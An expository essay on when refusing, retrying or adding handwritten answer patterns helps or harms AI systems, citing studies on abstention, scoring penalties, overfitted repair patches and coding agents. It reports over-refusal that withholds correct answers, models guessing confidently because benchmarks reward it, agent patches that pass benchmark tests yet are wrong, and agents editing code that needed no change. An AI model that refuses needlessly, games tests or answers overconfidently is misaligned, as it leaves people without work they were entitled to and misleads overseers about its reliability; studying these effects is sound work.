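A system that searches documents can lose correct answers if it refuses whenever the documents lack enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents, sometimes because they had already learned the missing fact or guessed correctly from a few options. Joren and colleagues based refusals on both the check on the documents and the model's own confidence. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model.

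Training can produce the same trade-off as a refusal pattern, with fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its accuracy across all questions fell slightly because some of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

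Giving a system more ways to be careful can make its answers less reliable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B on 200 cases, made up of 50 synthetic patients at four stages of disclosure each. When the model could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. Yang and Wu then also let it ask for one more piece of information, after which it had to diagnose or defer to a clinician.

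With the new option, the model made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones. It lost 43 of its original correct diagnoses, while 15 of its 63 abstentions became correct. The error rate among the diagnoses it gave rose from 23.4% to 27.8%. The number of wrong diagnoses fell by only two, and the p-value of 0.864 that Yang and Wu report for the difference corresponds to 18 wrong diagnoses disappearing and 16 new ones appearing. They compared the two policies on only one model, and the 200 cases came from 50 patients.

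### Repair and damage among 540 retried answers

A trigger can be a score instead of a set of words, and an action can be a second attempt instead of a fixed answer. The gains and losses are counted the same way. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured both in October 2026 on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old, weak model. The model answered 367 questions (27.82%) correctly on its first attempt.

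A detector then analyzed the model's working and flagged the 540 answers that seemed most likely to be wrong. It checked, for example, whether the equations were true and whether the model had used the numbers in the question. The model answered each flagged question again, this time with worked examples chosen for the suspected type of mistake, and the new answer replaced the old one.

| First answer | Retry correct | Retry wrong | Total |
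|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| Wrong | 58 | 415 | 473 |

The detector was right about 473 of the 540 flagged answers, or 87.6%. But the retries repaired 58 wrong answers and damaged 50 correct ones, for a net gain of 8. Accuracy rose to 28.43%, an increase that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50).

Hegde gives a formula for the balance. Let N be the number of flagged answers and π the share of them that are wrong. Let R be the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry corrects, and D the damage rate, the share of flagged correct answers that it makes wrong. The change in the number of correct answers is

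$$\Delta = N\,\bigl(\pi R - (1-\pi) D\bigr)$$

which is positive only if

$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

Here R is 58/473, or 12.3%, and D is 50/67, or 74.6%. The break-even point is therefore 85.9%, and the detector exceeded it by only 1.7 points. With the same repair and damage rates, a detector that was right 80% of the time would have lowered the model's accuracy.

The repair rate was low because in about two thirds of the failures, every equation was true and the model had correctly carried out the wrong plan. A retry then had no false equation to correct, so the model was simply attempting the same problem again. Hegde estimates that, if the other rates stayed the same, a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained 66 answers, and doubling the repair rate would have gained about as many.

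Retrying the flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points on 400 development questions, compared with 0.6 points on the test set. Hegde had also used the development questions to calibrate the system, which may explain part of the gap, and treats the development result as supporting evidence only.

In the invented exam, the thirty answer patterns matched 50 questions that the system already answered, 20 of them wrongly, so π is 40%. The patterns corrected 8 of the 20 wrong answers, a repair rate of 40%, and replaced 10 of the 30 correct answers with wrong ones or refusals, a damage rate of 33%. At these rates, the formula gives a break-even point of 45%. Because π is below that, the patterns cause a net loss of two correct answers on these questions. Their whole gain in accuracy comes from questions that the system used to refuse.

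An answer pattern that matches only refused questions can never lower accuracy, because none of those questions was being answered correctly before. This holds even if 99% of the pattern's answers are wrong.

### Why better systems have more to lose

The damage a change does depends partly on how many correct answers it can alter. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without giving them any new information. Since the request applies to every question, π is the share of questions the model first got wrong. The change in accuracy is π times the repair rate, minus the initial accuracy times the damage rate.

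Two of Meta's models each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers when they reconsidered them, but one gained accuracy and the other lost it. Llama-3.1-8B started with 17.4% of the GSM8K questions right. It changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had so few correct answers that its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started with 89.3% right on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It changed just 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but these outnumbered its corrections because it had few wrong answers to begin with, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The two models worked on different tasks, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic and is not a controlled experiment.

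A rule that helps an early version of a system can therefore hurt a later one, even if its repair and damage rates stay the same. A developer who works only from the list of failures will not notice, because the answers the rule damages were never on that list.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined those cases for coding agents that consult stored solutions to earlier problems. It took 76 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without any memory, then reviewed the failed attempts of agents with one of five memory systems. It found 115 failures in which a stored solution had visibly shaped the faulty decision. Typically, the agent had applied an old solution without checking that it suited the new task.

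### When a pattern helps on every measure

None of this makes harm inevitable. For an answer pattern, let a be the number of new questions that it moves from refused to correct, and b the number that it moves from refused to wrong. Let c be the number that it moves from correct to wrong, and d the number that it moves from wrong to correct. If e is the error rate among answers before the change, and the pattern answers at least one question that the system used to refuse, then:

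- Accuracy rises if a + d > c.
- The error rate among answers falls if (b + c − d)/(a + b) < e.
- The number of wrong answers does not rise if d ≥ b + c.

The condition on the number of wrong answers is the strictest, because a pattern that meets it also meets the other two if the system already had some wrong answers. An answer pattern therefore helps or does no harm on every measure if it corrects at least as many wrong answers as it creates.

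The thirty invented patterns correct 8 wrong answers and create 100. They also fail the condition on the error rate, since (90 + 10 − 8)/150 is 61%, far above 14.3%. In answering the 150 refused questions, they could have added at most a net 21 wrong answers without raising the error rate.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that all thirty refusals had one cause, such as a date format that the system could not read. The developer fixes it, and the fix applies to the same 200 exam questions. The system now answers 140 of the 150 refused questions correctly and 10 wrongly, corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones. The exam result is 752 correct, 98 wrong and 150 refused. Accuracy rises to 75.2%, the error rate among answers falls to 11.5%, and there are two fewer wrong answers. The frozen set would show the same rise to 90% as it did with the thirty separate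 patterns, so the developer could not use it to distinguish the two kinds of change.

A refusal pattern cannot raise accuracy or add a wrong answer. It lowers the error rate among answers if the answers it withholds are wrong more often than the system's answers overall, and it lowers accuracy unless every answer it withholds is wrong.

Some real repairs come close to meeting these conditions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that translate word problems into formal code for a solver. When models reviewed and rewrote their own code, they broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct programs (11.8%) and repaired fewer than they broke.

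Vaccarino and colleagues then replaced the model's review with fixed checks for specific faults, such as a mismatch between the number of objects in the problem and in the code. Their system kept a rewrite only if it ran properly and a second round of checks detected fewer faults. It broke 110 of 8,528 correct programs, or 1.3%, and its accuracy was 12.9 points higher than without any repair. The checks used no reference answers, and the researchers had developed them on examples outside the evaluation.

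The checks and the acceptance rule both contributed. The checks still wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct logic programs that the researchers examined, compared with 90.6% for the model's own review. The acceptance rule then blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer. Adding that rule to the model's own review, without the better checks, improved accuracy by only 1.1 points on average.

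A correction made for one case can also help with another if the same action is right for both. In a second set of 100 tasks, from insurance and consulting, Zhang and Lin's agent completed 42 with no record of an earlier task, 23 with the record of a failed attempt, and 67 when the record included the repair. One lesson that carried over was to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, which was right whatever the customer wanted. In the banking, law and consulting tasks, by contrast, a corrected record described one method of discounting future cash flows as approved by the user. The agent used that method for a new request that explicitly asked for a different one, although it had also worked out the right figures.

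## Why a pattern made for one case fails on others without warning

A pattern that a developer writes for one failed question will almost always fix that question. The argument that it may fail on others without anyone noticing has four premises:

1. The pattern was bound to pass on the question that inspired it, so passing there is no evidence about other questions.
2. Few other questions in the frozen set match its trigger, so the developer has little else to judge it by.
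3. New questions that match the trigger may need a different answer.
4. The pattern gives its answer in the same form whether it is right or wrong, and often where the system used to refuse.

If all four hold, some of the patterns a developer adds will probably give confidently wrong answers, and the frozen set will not show which ones. Whether most patterns are bad depends on how often questions that match the same pattern need different answers, which the developer can only learn from new questions.

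### How much a few successes prove

A pattern's precision is the share of matching questions that it answers correctly. Suppose one pattern has a precision of 10% and another 90%. Both correctly answer the question that inspired them, because the developer read the reference answer before writing the pattern, so that result cannot show which pattern is better. Testing each pattern on a new question, drawn at random from those it matches, is more informative, because the better pattern is nine times as likely to answer correctly.

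One independent success is still weak evidence. A pattern with precision p answers n independent questions correctly with probability pⁿ. The lower limit at 95% confidence is the precision at which that probability is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a pattern has been tested once and was right, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its accuracy is 5%. One success cannot rule out a pattern that is right one time in twenty, because such a pattern has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the pattern was right in 20 tests out of 20, the limit is 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%.

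| Independent questions, all answered correctly | Lower limit on precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single mistake lowers the limit considerably: 19 successes out of 20 support only 78%.

Collecting the questions takes work. The library's Sunday pattern matched 1.2% of questions, so its developer would have to go through about 1,700 new questions to find 20 that match, and about 4,900 to find 59. The developer could make up matching questions instead, but would probably think of the same uses they had in mind when writing the trigger and miss the same exceptions.

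Testing patterns as a group takes less work than testing each one separately. If a developer draws one independent question for each of thirty patterns and all thirty answers are right, the average precision of the patterns is at least 90% at 95% confidence. The developer learns little about any one pattern this way, but if only 17 answers are right, they know that their way of writing patterns is unreliable.

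*Overfitting*, a section of an online textbook on AI, describes Laplace smoothing, a simple way to get a best guess of a pattern's precision rather than a lower limit. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results, so one success out of one gives an estimate of 2/3, and 20 out of 20 gives 21/22, or about 95%. This is the best estimate if every precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. A developer who has measured earlier patterns can instead start from their average precision, which was 44% for the thirty patterns in the invented exam.

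The textbook describes a website that ranks restaurants by average rating. Restaurants whose only rating is five stars rank first, though they are unlikely to be the best. Ranking patterns by success rate would have the same fault.

The calculation covers only what the test results establish, though, and a developer usually knows more than that. Someone who has read the library's timetable does not need twenty successes before trusting a rule that states Northgate's Sunday hours, because understanding why an answer is right can justify much more confidence than the results alone. But this knowledge is mostly about the answer, and a pattern with a true answer can still fail because of its trigger.

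### Wording, exceptions and clashes

The library's pattern answers "4 pm" whenever a question contains "close" and "Sunday". It can fail by matching a question's wording but not its meaning. For example, a reader who asks "Is there a branch close to the station that opens on Sunday?" gets the answer "4 pm". The developer can remove this error by also requiring the word "Northgate", but the pattern then matches fewer questions.

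A pattern can also match the right kind of question but lack an exception. "What time does Northgate close on Easter Sunday?" is about closing times at Northgate, but the branch does not open that day. The pattern was written for a question about an ordinary Sunday, so nothing in that question pointed to the exception.

Two patterns can conflict even if each is right about its own case. Suppose the system uses the first pattern that matches, and an older pattern answers any question containing "Easter" by saying that the library is closed over the Easter weekend. If the developer puts the new Sunday pattern first, the question about Easter Sunday, which used to get a correct answer, now gets "4 pm". If the developer puts it last, the older pattern matches "What time does Northgate close on the Sunday after Easter?" and wrongly answers that the library is closed. Neither order works for both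 questions, so the developer has to rewrite at least one trigger.

The number of possible clashes between patterns grows faster than the number of patterns. Thirty patterns form 435 pairs, and a frozen set of 100 questions may not contain any question that matches both patterns in a pair. Each pattern can then work on the question it was written for, while two patterns together fail on a new question that matches both.

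### Learned rules that cover few cases

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in rules that a program learns from data. A decision tree, for example, is equivalent to a list of rules that each assign a category to the cases meeting their conditions. Researchers call each rule a disjunct and measure its size by the number of training examples it classifies correctly. In *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) used two datasets to draw attention to disjuncts that cover only a few training examples, which make far more errors than large ones.

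Weiss and Hirsh measured the effect on 30 datasets in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (2000). They used a program called C4.5 to build decision trees and tested each tree on examples not used to build it. In most experiments they switched off pruning, a step that removes many of the small rules.

On one dataset of 435 voting records from the US Congress, the tree had an overall error rate of 6.9%. Rules that had correctly classified at most four training examples produced 73% of the errors but only 5.1% of the correct answers. These figures imply that those rules were wrong about half the time, compared with about 2% for the other rules.

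The voting records are an extreme case. Across the 30 datasets, the smallest rules that together gave 10% of the correct answers also gave between 10% and 85% of the wrong ones, with a median of about 32%. Errors were most concentrated in small rules on datasets where the tree was accurate overall, because its large rules then made hardly any mistakes. A second program, RIPPER, which learns rules directly, gave similar results and had the highest concentrations on the same ten datasets.

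In *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, Weiss (1995) found that when a subject contains rare cases, small rules can fail because of errors in the data, missing attributes or too few training examples. Similarly, in case-by-case development, a reference answer may be wrong, a question may leave out the name of the branch, and the developer may have seen only one example. Mislabelled training examples are a particular problem because they look like genuine exceptions. When Weiss and Hirsh added 10% random label noise to the ten datasets where errors were most concentrated, the average size of the rules that classified examples fell to one ninth of its original value.

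Some exceptions are real, however, so a system needs narrow rules to handle them. Weiss and Hirsh note that a learner cannot remove all its small rules and remain highly accurate. After pruning, larger rules cover the cases that the removed rules handled, and these larger rules then make more mistakes. Pruning lowered the average error rate only from 18.4% to 17.5%. If the smallest rules, covering 10% of the examples, had been as accurate as the rest, the error rate would have been 15.2%. In the eight datasets where errors were least concentrated in small rules, pruning raised the error rate overall.

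Deleting every narrow pattern would therefore be a poor remedy. A system could instead keep them but decline to answer when the only matching pattern has little evidence. Weiss and Hirsh suggest something close to this for datasets whose errors are concentrated in small rules. On such datasets, answering fewer cases can make the remaining answers much more precise.

The error rates of decision trees do not predict those of handwritten patterns. A tree-learning program chooses conditions only by how well they fit the examples, whereas a developer who understands the cause of one case can write a general rule from it. But the program checks its rules against the whole training set, while a developer in a hurry may look at only one question.

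### Why the wrong answers look reliable

Chow's rule requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, but an ordinary answer pattern doesn't produce one. Its trigger either matches or doesn't, and when it matches, the system returns the same "4 pm" whether the pattern's precision is 99% or 20%.

Developers often add a pattern because the system refused to answer a question. Users could tell from the refusal that they could not rely on the system for that kind of question. The pattern removes this warning for every question that matches its trigger, even though the developer has checked the answer to only one of them.

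Models that estimate probabilities can have a milder form of the same fault. *Overfitting* describes a model trained on eight examples that gave a probability of about 2% for a combination it had seen only once. The textbook calls this overconfidence because one example cannot justify such an extreme figure, and the model grew more confident as training continued. A pattern that always answers "4 pm" is even more overconfident, because the system in effect treats one case as grounds for certainty.

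The system gives no warning because of how it was designed, and developers can change that. They could record how often each pattern is right on independent questions and let the system answer only when the pattern's estimated precision reaches, say, 90%. With Laplace smoothing, a pattern would need eight successes and no failures. If the developer required the 95% lower confidence limit to reach 90%, the pattern would need 29 successes and no failures. Until then, the system could keep refusing to answer or add a warning to the answer.

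A pattern in a language model's prompt is less rigid than one in code. The model may disregard the instruction because the question is about Easter, or it may follow the instruction but add a caveat. Developers cannot count on either, so they would have to test how the model answers questions that match the pattern's wording but need a different answer.

### Do uncertain errors become confident ones?

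In *Certainty-Validity*, Anderson (2026) reports that further training can turn uncertain errors into confident ones. The experiment used an unusual neural network whose units take a positive value, a negative value or zero. Anderson trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and tested it on 20,058 reviews after each pass through the training data. A prediction counted as confident if it met a threshold of 0.7.

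| | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| Confident and correct | 13,462 | 14,748 | 16,857 |
| Confident and wrong | 1,507 | 2,029 | 2,275 |
| Uncertain and correct | 3,007 | 1,840 | 453 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 2,082 | 1,441 | 473 |

Between the first pass and the ninth, accuracy rose by about four points while the number of confident errors rose by half. Confident errors went from 42% to 83% of all errors.

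The counts do not fully support Anderson's conclusion that the model had not learned to classify the difficult reviews and had merely become confident about its mistakes. Total errors fell from 3,589 to 2,748, so the model must have corrected its answers on at least 841 reviews. The table gives only totals, so it cannot show whether the new confident errors were on the same reviews as the old uncertain ones. The error rate among confident predictions rose only from 10.1% to 11.9%, because most of the predictions that became confident were correct.

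Anderson's summary score has a flaw too. It multiplies the accuracy of the confident predictions by the share of errors that were uncertain. If a model corrected all its uncertain errors and changed nothing else, that share would drop to zero and so would the score, although the model would have improved.

The experiment is also limited. Anderson reports no repeated runs, and accuracy was unstable, falling to 68% after the third pass and 63% after the seventh before recovering. Anderson also cautions that ordinary neural networks may behave differently. Most importantly, the experiment trained a model's weights and added no rules. It is an example of accuracy and confident errors rising together, but provides almost no evidence about how often answer patterns cause this.

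### Software patches that pass their tests

Software repair offers better evidence on narrow fixes, because researchers can run a repaired program on tests that were not used to repair it. Smith, Barr and colleagues did this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) with 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The course instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and the researchers generated most of the other with software that analysed a correct solution.

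The repair tools GenProg and TrpAutoRepair edit a program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program until a version passes all the tests provided. A successful patch is therefore guaranteed to pass those tests, just as an answer pattern is guaranteed to work on the question that inspired it. On a separate, independent set of tests, the median patch from each tool passed only 75%. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was more likely to reduce the number of independent tests the program passed than to increase it.

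The students' own fixes also overfitted, although they never saw the instructor's tests. After each submission, they learned only how many tests their program had passed. More thorough tests led to better patches from the tools.

These programs were tiny, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and each set had only six to ten tests. The repair tools were primitive by current standards. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in another family of tools, which create patches by analysing what the code means instead of by trial and error.

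Modern AI agents write much more sophisticated patches, but many of these also fail outside the original tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The patches came from the 30 agents at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025.

Yu and colleagues then used a language model to write stronger tests in two stages. The first stage added tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. In the second stage, the model wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

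Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and sorted them by the type of error.

| Type of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 | A button should have required permission to add records, but the patch required permission to add and to change them |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | The patch corrected one way of creating an object and left others unchanged |
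| Wrong data type | 7 | The patch passed on a password without first converting it to text |
| Boundary case | 6 | The patch handled ordinary lists of values but turned an empty one into invalid code |
| Off by one | 1 | The patch looked one place too far down a list |
| Other | 4 | |

Several of these resemble the failures of answer patterns. The boundary case is a missing exception. The button is close to a clash between an old rule and a new one, because the agent added the new condition but left in the old one it should have replaced. The original tests missed the mistake because none of them included a user who could add records but not change them.

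Some faulty patches do give a warning, so the parallel is imperfect. A program that receives a number where it needs text may stop with an error message, which is more like a refusal than a confidently wrong answer. But the faulty button disappears for some users, who may never learn that they should have had it.

The new tests rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches, but users of the patched programs would probably meet errors far less often, because Yu and colleagues looked for inputs that would expose mistakes, and few people use a number as a database password without quotation marks. The patches are also not independent, because many agents worked on the same 500 problems and often made the same mistake. The missing password conversion alone accounted for 25 patches. The study also does not show that repeated tuning caused the errors, since it did not examine how developers had built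 the agents.

Some of the stronger tests had the same weakness as the patches. The language model could see the correct patch when it wrote the tests, and for 53 of the 500 problems it turned incidental details of that patch into requirements. One reference patch shortened a displayed value to 42 characters, a limit that wasn't in the problem report, and the new test rejected valid patches that displayed more. Yu and colleagues found these tests by hand and corrected them. When they left out all 53 problems instead, the remaining tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041.

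## How the scoring rule hides or exposes new wrong answers

Testing on new questions exposes a bad pattern only if a wrong answer and a refusal receive different scores. Under accuracy, both score zero. If a system would answer a question correctly with probability p, answering adds p to its expected score and refusing adds nothing. A guess can therefore never lower accuracy, even when p is 1%, and a developer who cares only about accuracy should replace every refusal with a guess.

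In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful response, but a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains false statements.

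*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Refused | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Error rate among answers | 56.5% | 78.9% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model by 4.6 points, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

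The argument proves that guessing improves a model's expected score under this kind of scoring, but not how much of real models' guessing results from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate the two experimentally. The incentive is more direct for handwritten answer patterns, because the developer sees the score rise after adding each one.

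### A penalty set by a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and a refusal earns zero.

To see why this works, call the penalty L. A system that answers correctly with probability p gains one point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Answering beats refusing if

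$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If L = t/(1 − t), then 1 + L = 1/(1 − t), so L/(1 + L) = t. A system therefore gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold, t.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a threshold of 75%, for example, a system that is right three times out of four gains three points for its right answers and loses three for the wrong one. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the later version.) On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of 1/3 gives random guessing an average score of zero. Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

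Evaluators can get the same effect by giving t points for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The two scores rank systems in the same order because one is a rescaled version of the other.

### Penalties on the invented exam

On the invented exam of 1,000 questions, the thirty answer patterns raised the system's correct answers from 600 to 658 and its wrong answers from 100 to 192. The table applies three penalties to these counts and to the counts from the ten refusal patterns and the date-format repair, which started from the same system.

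| Penalty | Original system | Thirty answer patterns | Ten refusal patterns | Date-format repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 658 | 565 | 752 |
| 1 | 500 | 466 | 490 | 654 |
| 3 | 300 | 82 | 340 | 458 |

The answer patterns add 58 correct answers and 92 wrong ones. This raises the score by 58 if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but lowers it by 34 with a penalty of 1 and by 218 with a penalty of 3. The break-even penalty is 58/92, or about 0.63, so the patterns make the system worse if a wrong answer does more than 0.63 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

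The refusal patterns remove 25 wrong answers but also 35 correct ones, so they raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 35/25, or 1.4. At penalties between 0.63 and 1.4, the original system scores higher than it does with either set of patterns. The date-format repair raises the score at every penalty because it adds correct answers and removes wrong ones.

A penalty for wrong answers can expose them only on questions the test includes. On the frozen set, the answer patterns added 30 correct answers and no wrong ones, so the score rose by 30 points whatever the penalty. To detect the new wrong answers, the developer needs both a penalty and new questions.

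High penalties also make scores noisier, because a few wrong answers can change the total a lot. On 100 questions, the original system's total score has a standard error of 4.9 points without a penalty and 11.9 points with a penalty of 3.

### Error rate against coverage

A developer who doesn't know the right penalty can measure a system's performance at every confidence threshold. This approach goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and showed how the error rate depends on the share rejected. Under the penalty described above, the best strategy for any test-taker is to follow Chow's rule and answer only when confidence exceeds a set threshold.

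El-Yaniv and Wiener call the result of varying the threshold the risk-coverage trade-off (*On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*). To plot it, a developer sorts a system's answers by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, then the most confident 20%, and so on until the system answers everything. Coverage is the percentage of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

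If the system's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the curve starts low and rises as less certain answers are included. Confidence can be accurate on average without doing this. A system that reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its curve is flat because its confidence gives no reason to withhold one answer before another.

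The curve helps distinguish a better system from one that only answers more questions. Any system can raise its coverage by lowering its threshold, but this normally raises its error rate too, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed. On the invented exam, the thirty answer patterns and the date-format repair both raised coverage from 70% to 85%, but the error rate among answers was 22.6% with the patterns and 11.5% with the repair.

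The developer can also bring the new system back to the old coverage of 70%. The patterns gave 200 answers, and nothing in their output indicates which are right. If the developer withholds 150 of these at random, the system gives on average 592 correct and 108 wrong answers. That is an error rate of 15.4%, slightly worse than the original system's 14.3%. For the repaired system, withholding 150 answers at random leaves the expected error rate at 11.5%, so the repair is a real improvement.

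Alternatively, the developer can make the original system give its best guess on the questions it refused. The patterns were right on 40% of the refused questions they answered. If the original system's guesses on those same questions are right as often, lowering its threshold for answering would have achieved as much as adding the patterns.

When two systems' curves cross, one system is better for cautious uses with low coverage, and the other is better for uses that need more answers.

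### Do models refuse more when errors cost more?

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could decline to answer and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer. The questions came from GSM8K and two harder tests, one in medicine and one in science. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong scores −9.1 points per question, while one that declines every question scores zero.

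Kalai and colleagues found a stronger effect in four newer models, which refused more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose. But all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. The newer models and the more obscure questions may both explain the difference from the earlier result.

They also tested a way to reduce wrong answers, in which a model answers twice and refuses if the answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed far more wrong answers than correct ones.

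Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that models need training to refuse, and developed a method called Reinforced Hesitation. During training, the model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a separate run for each value of λ.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but later only about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

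The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics and measured it on 2,538 problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A training penalty of 1 reduced correct answers by one percentage point and removed nearly half of the wrong ones. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but also reduced correct ones by about 25 points. The model trained with a penalty of 1 therefore scores highest of the three when the scoring rule deducts between about 0.2 and 7 points for a wrong answer. These figures may make the models look slightly better than they are, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep.

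They also tried to train one model that would adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A developer cannot yet assume that stating a high penalty in the prompt will make a system cautious enough.

A model may fail to refuse because it is wrongly confident or because it answers despite low confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by asking the model for its confidence, then calculating the score it would have had if it had followed Chow's rule with that confidence. Tests on coding agents provide some evidence that models act against their own conclusions.

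### Bugs that were already fixed

For a coding agent, the equivalent of a refusal is to leave the code alone. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, took ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent then received the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Four models attempted each task five times, and each submitted an unnecessary edit in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code unchanged in 40%.

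Ten tasks is a small sample, but Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency across 200 tasks in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. The five models they tested made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Part of the gap may be because Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation, whereas Mehta counted any submitted patch.

Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of already-fixed tasks in which each model correctly left the code alone.

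| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs, but it left the code unchanged 15 percentage points more often when the instructions explicitly allowed this. Because the recognition rates were so close, the difference came mostly from what Sonnet treated as success.

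The last instruction made both models more likely to wrongly leave the code unchanged when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. On 150 such tasks, the share with no change rose from 70.7% to 81.3% for Sonnet and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. The instruction did not noticeably reduce the number of successful repairs on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

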